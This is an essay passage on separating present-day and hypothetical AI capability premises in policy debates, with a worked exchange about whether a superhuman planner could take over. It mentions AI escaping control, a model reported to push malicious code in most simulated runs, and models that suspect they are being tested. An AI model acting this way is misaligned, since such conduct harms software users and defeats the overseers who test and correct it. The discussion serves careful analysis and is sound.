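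A law can reasonably restrict something that exists now because of what it might lead to, as laws on enriched uranium do. Sanders and Casar could defend the list by arguing that systems with these abilities are a short step from uncontrollable ones, which would be a bridge premise. Or they could argue that the abilities are already dangerous, and then they wouldn't need to mention superintelligence. Either argument would be better than relying on the word "superintelligence" to win support for a ban that covers much weaker AI. Signing the petition doesn't mean agreeing to ban AI that merely matches humans at many tasks.

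The parts of the bill also rest on different capability premises, so people can accept one part and reject another. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, but opposes the bill because of its permanent ban.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), sorts AI policies by how capable one expects AI to become. The three "pills" are accepting what AI can already do, accepting that it will be able to do much more (AGI), and accepting that within our lifetimes it will do nearly everything better than people (superintelligence). In August 2026 Mowshowitz thought the AGI premise was enough to justify most policies under serious discussion, including safety testing, audits, transparency rules and export controls. He thought people would need to expect superintelligence before they supported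 policies that require serious sacrifices, such as an international pause on frontier development. If he is right, dismissing superintelligence as science fiction doesn't refute the case for audits, because that case needs only the AGI premise.

However, these categories mix what AI can do with what would happen as a result. Mowshowitz says that people who accept AGI but not superintelligence can be recognized by their belief that daily life will stay much the same. But someone could expect machines to surpass people at nearly everything and still think that laws and chip shortages would limit the effects, as many of the surveyed economists apparently did. Mowshowitz would classify this person as doubting the capability.

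### A procedure for debates

People can avoid most premise shifts by following four steps:

1. Name the abilities of the AI under discussion and say how they compare with people's. Don't assume any ability that nobody has named, unless it follows from one that somebody has.
2. Label each premise "today" if it is true of existing AI, "supposed" if it is part of the supposition or follows from it, and "both" if it is true now and would still be true in the supposed case.
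3. Before using a "today" premise to draw a conclusion about the supposed AI, state a bridge premise and the evidence for it.
4. Announce any change to the AI's abilities, and recheck the steps that relied on the old ones.

With these rules, the conversation between A and B might go as follows.

| Step in the conversation | Label |
|---|---|
| A asks B to suppose an AI that out-plans every human, but is no better than an average person at persuasion or hacking | Supposed |
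| A says it would foresee a shutdown | Supposed (follows from planning) |
| B says chatbots lose track of long tasks, can't find a bridge premise, and withdraws the point | Today |
| B says people control the police, the army and the power stations | Both |
| B says that taking these over would require many people's help, however good the plan was | Both |
| A says the AI could break into their computers instead, and announces that it is now also an expert hacker | Supposed (changed) |
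| B agrees to the change and reconsiders whether the AI would still need people's help | Supposed |

A and B may never agree, but they are now arguing about whether planning and hacking can replace human cooperation. They could look at how past coups succeeded, or at how far an intruder can get with only computer access.

The labels are just as useful for people who worry about AI. *Why They Disagree* found four speakers who argued that AI systems will "develop advanced autonomous capabilities or escape human control", turn hostile, and destroy or nearly destroy humanity. The "or" covers two very different kinds of system, since an AI can escape from a test without being able to destroy anyone. The first step of the procedure would require the speakers to say which kind they mean.

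Suppose A now argues, "In July, a model used fake accounts to push malicious code into a real project. A machine that out-plans every human would do the same, and nobody could stop it." A's first sentence is about today's systems. "Would do the same" is about the supposed machine, and A gives no bridge premise connecting the two. "Nobody could stop it" assumes that the machine has abilities beyond planning, and perhaps also that nobody else has a powerful AI for defense.

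A could repair the argument like this: "Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of simulated runs, perhaps because training had rewarded it for convenient beliefs that helped it finish tasks. If developers train the planner the same way, it may also find excuses to harm people in its way. If it is also an expert hacker, and the defenders have no comparable AI, it could do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it."

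This conclusion is more modest, and B can see where to attack it. The two can now discuss evidence for the bridge premise. B may cite the better behaviour of Anthropic's later models, and A may answer that those models were more likely to suspect they were being tested.

### Uneven abilities

Naming an AI's abilities is harder if they are very uneven. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2025 that AI will probably continue to be "jagged", with abilities far above human level in some areas and well below it in others. A reader of Mowshowitz's post expected AI to become superhuman in formal areas such as mathematics and coding, where developers can generate unlimited training data, but to improve slowly almost everywhere else. If they are right, a single label such as "AGI" will be as unhelpful in debates as it is in surveys.

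The procedure can partly handle this, because it involves specifying the abilities an argument uses rather than a general level of intelligence. An argument about takeover might need only planning, hacking and the ability to run unattended for months. But even one ability can be uneven. The joint statement says that an AI could do well at a task on average and still do far worse than any human in the worst case. It also says that it wouldn't be surprising if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

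When A supposes an AI that "out-plans every human", B should ask whether it does so on average or every time. If A says on average, B may suppose that the AI occasionally makes an absurd mistake, and can argue that one such mistake would expose its plot. If A says every time, B can't make that argument, but may reasonably think such an AI is much less likely ever to exist.

### Granting too much

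A supposition can also make its subject seem more plausible than it is. If A and B spend an hour discussing what the planner would do, B may come away half believing in it. The way someone sets up an argument can have a similar effect. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that Cappelen and colleagues reverse the usual order of reasoning by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what might save it. They say this puts the burden of proof on sceptics. If A argues this way, B has to explain why humanity would survive, despite having agreed only to suppose that a powerful AI exists.

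B can guard against this by stating the planner's probability at the start and repeating it next to any conclusion. This keeps the "if" that Nordmann saw disappearing from ethical debates. B should also check that the supposition includes nothing about the AI's goals unless both of them meant to include it.

Sceptics and companies can also add unsupported assumptions to a premise. A company might ask legislators to suppose "a safe and highly capable assistant" and then discuss only its benefits. The legislators would have granted that it was safe without hearing any evidence.

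### When the disagreement remains

Stating every premise may not bring people closer to agreement. In their *Guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 is hard to find, and observe that it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another. Agreeing on a definition of advanced AI won't settle, for example, how quickly it will spread through society once it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor claim it will spread slowly, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against that claim.

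Some people agree about AI's future capability and still expect opposite outcomes. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups who both expect superintelligence soon. They differ mainly over whether its makers will be able to control it, so one group thinks whoever builds it first will be able to dominate the world, and the other thinks it will escape everyone's control. More forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive won't settle this disagreement, but research on controlling AI might.

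People who disagree about capability can say in advance what would change their minds. Mowshowitz asks readers who accept AGI but not superintelligence to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never be able to do. The joint statement describes work under way on measures that would show early which of its two futures is coming.
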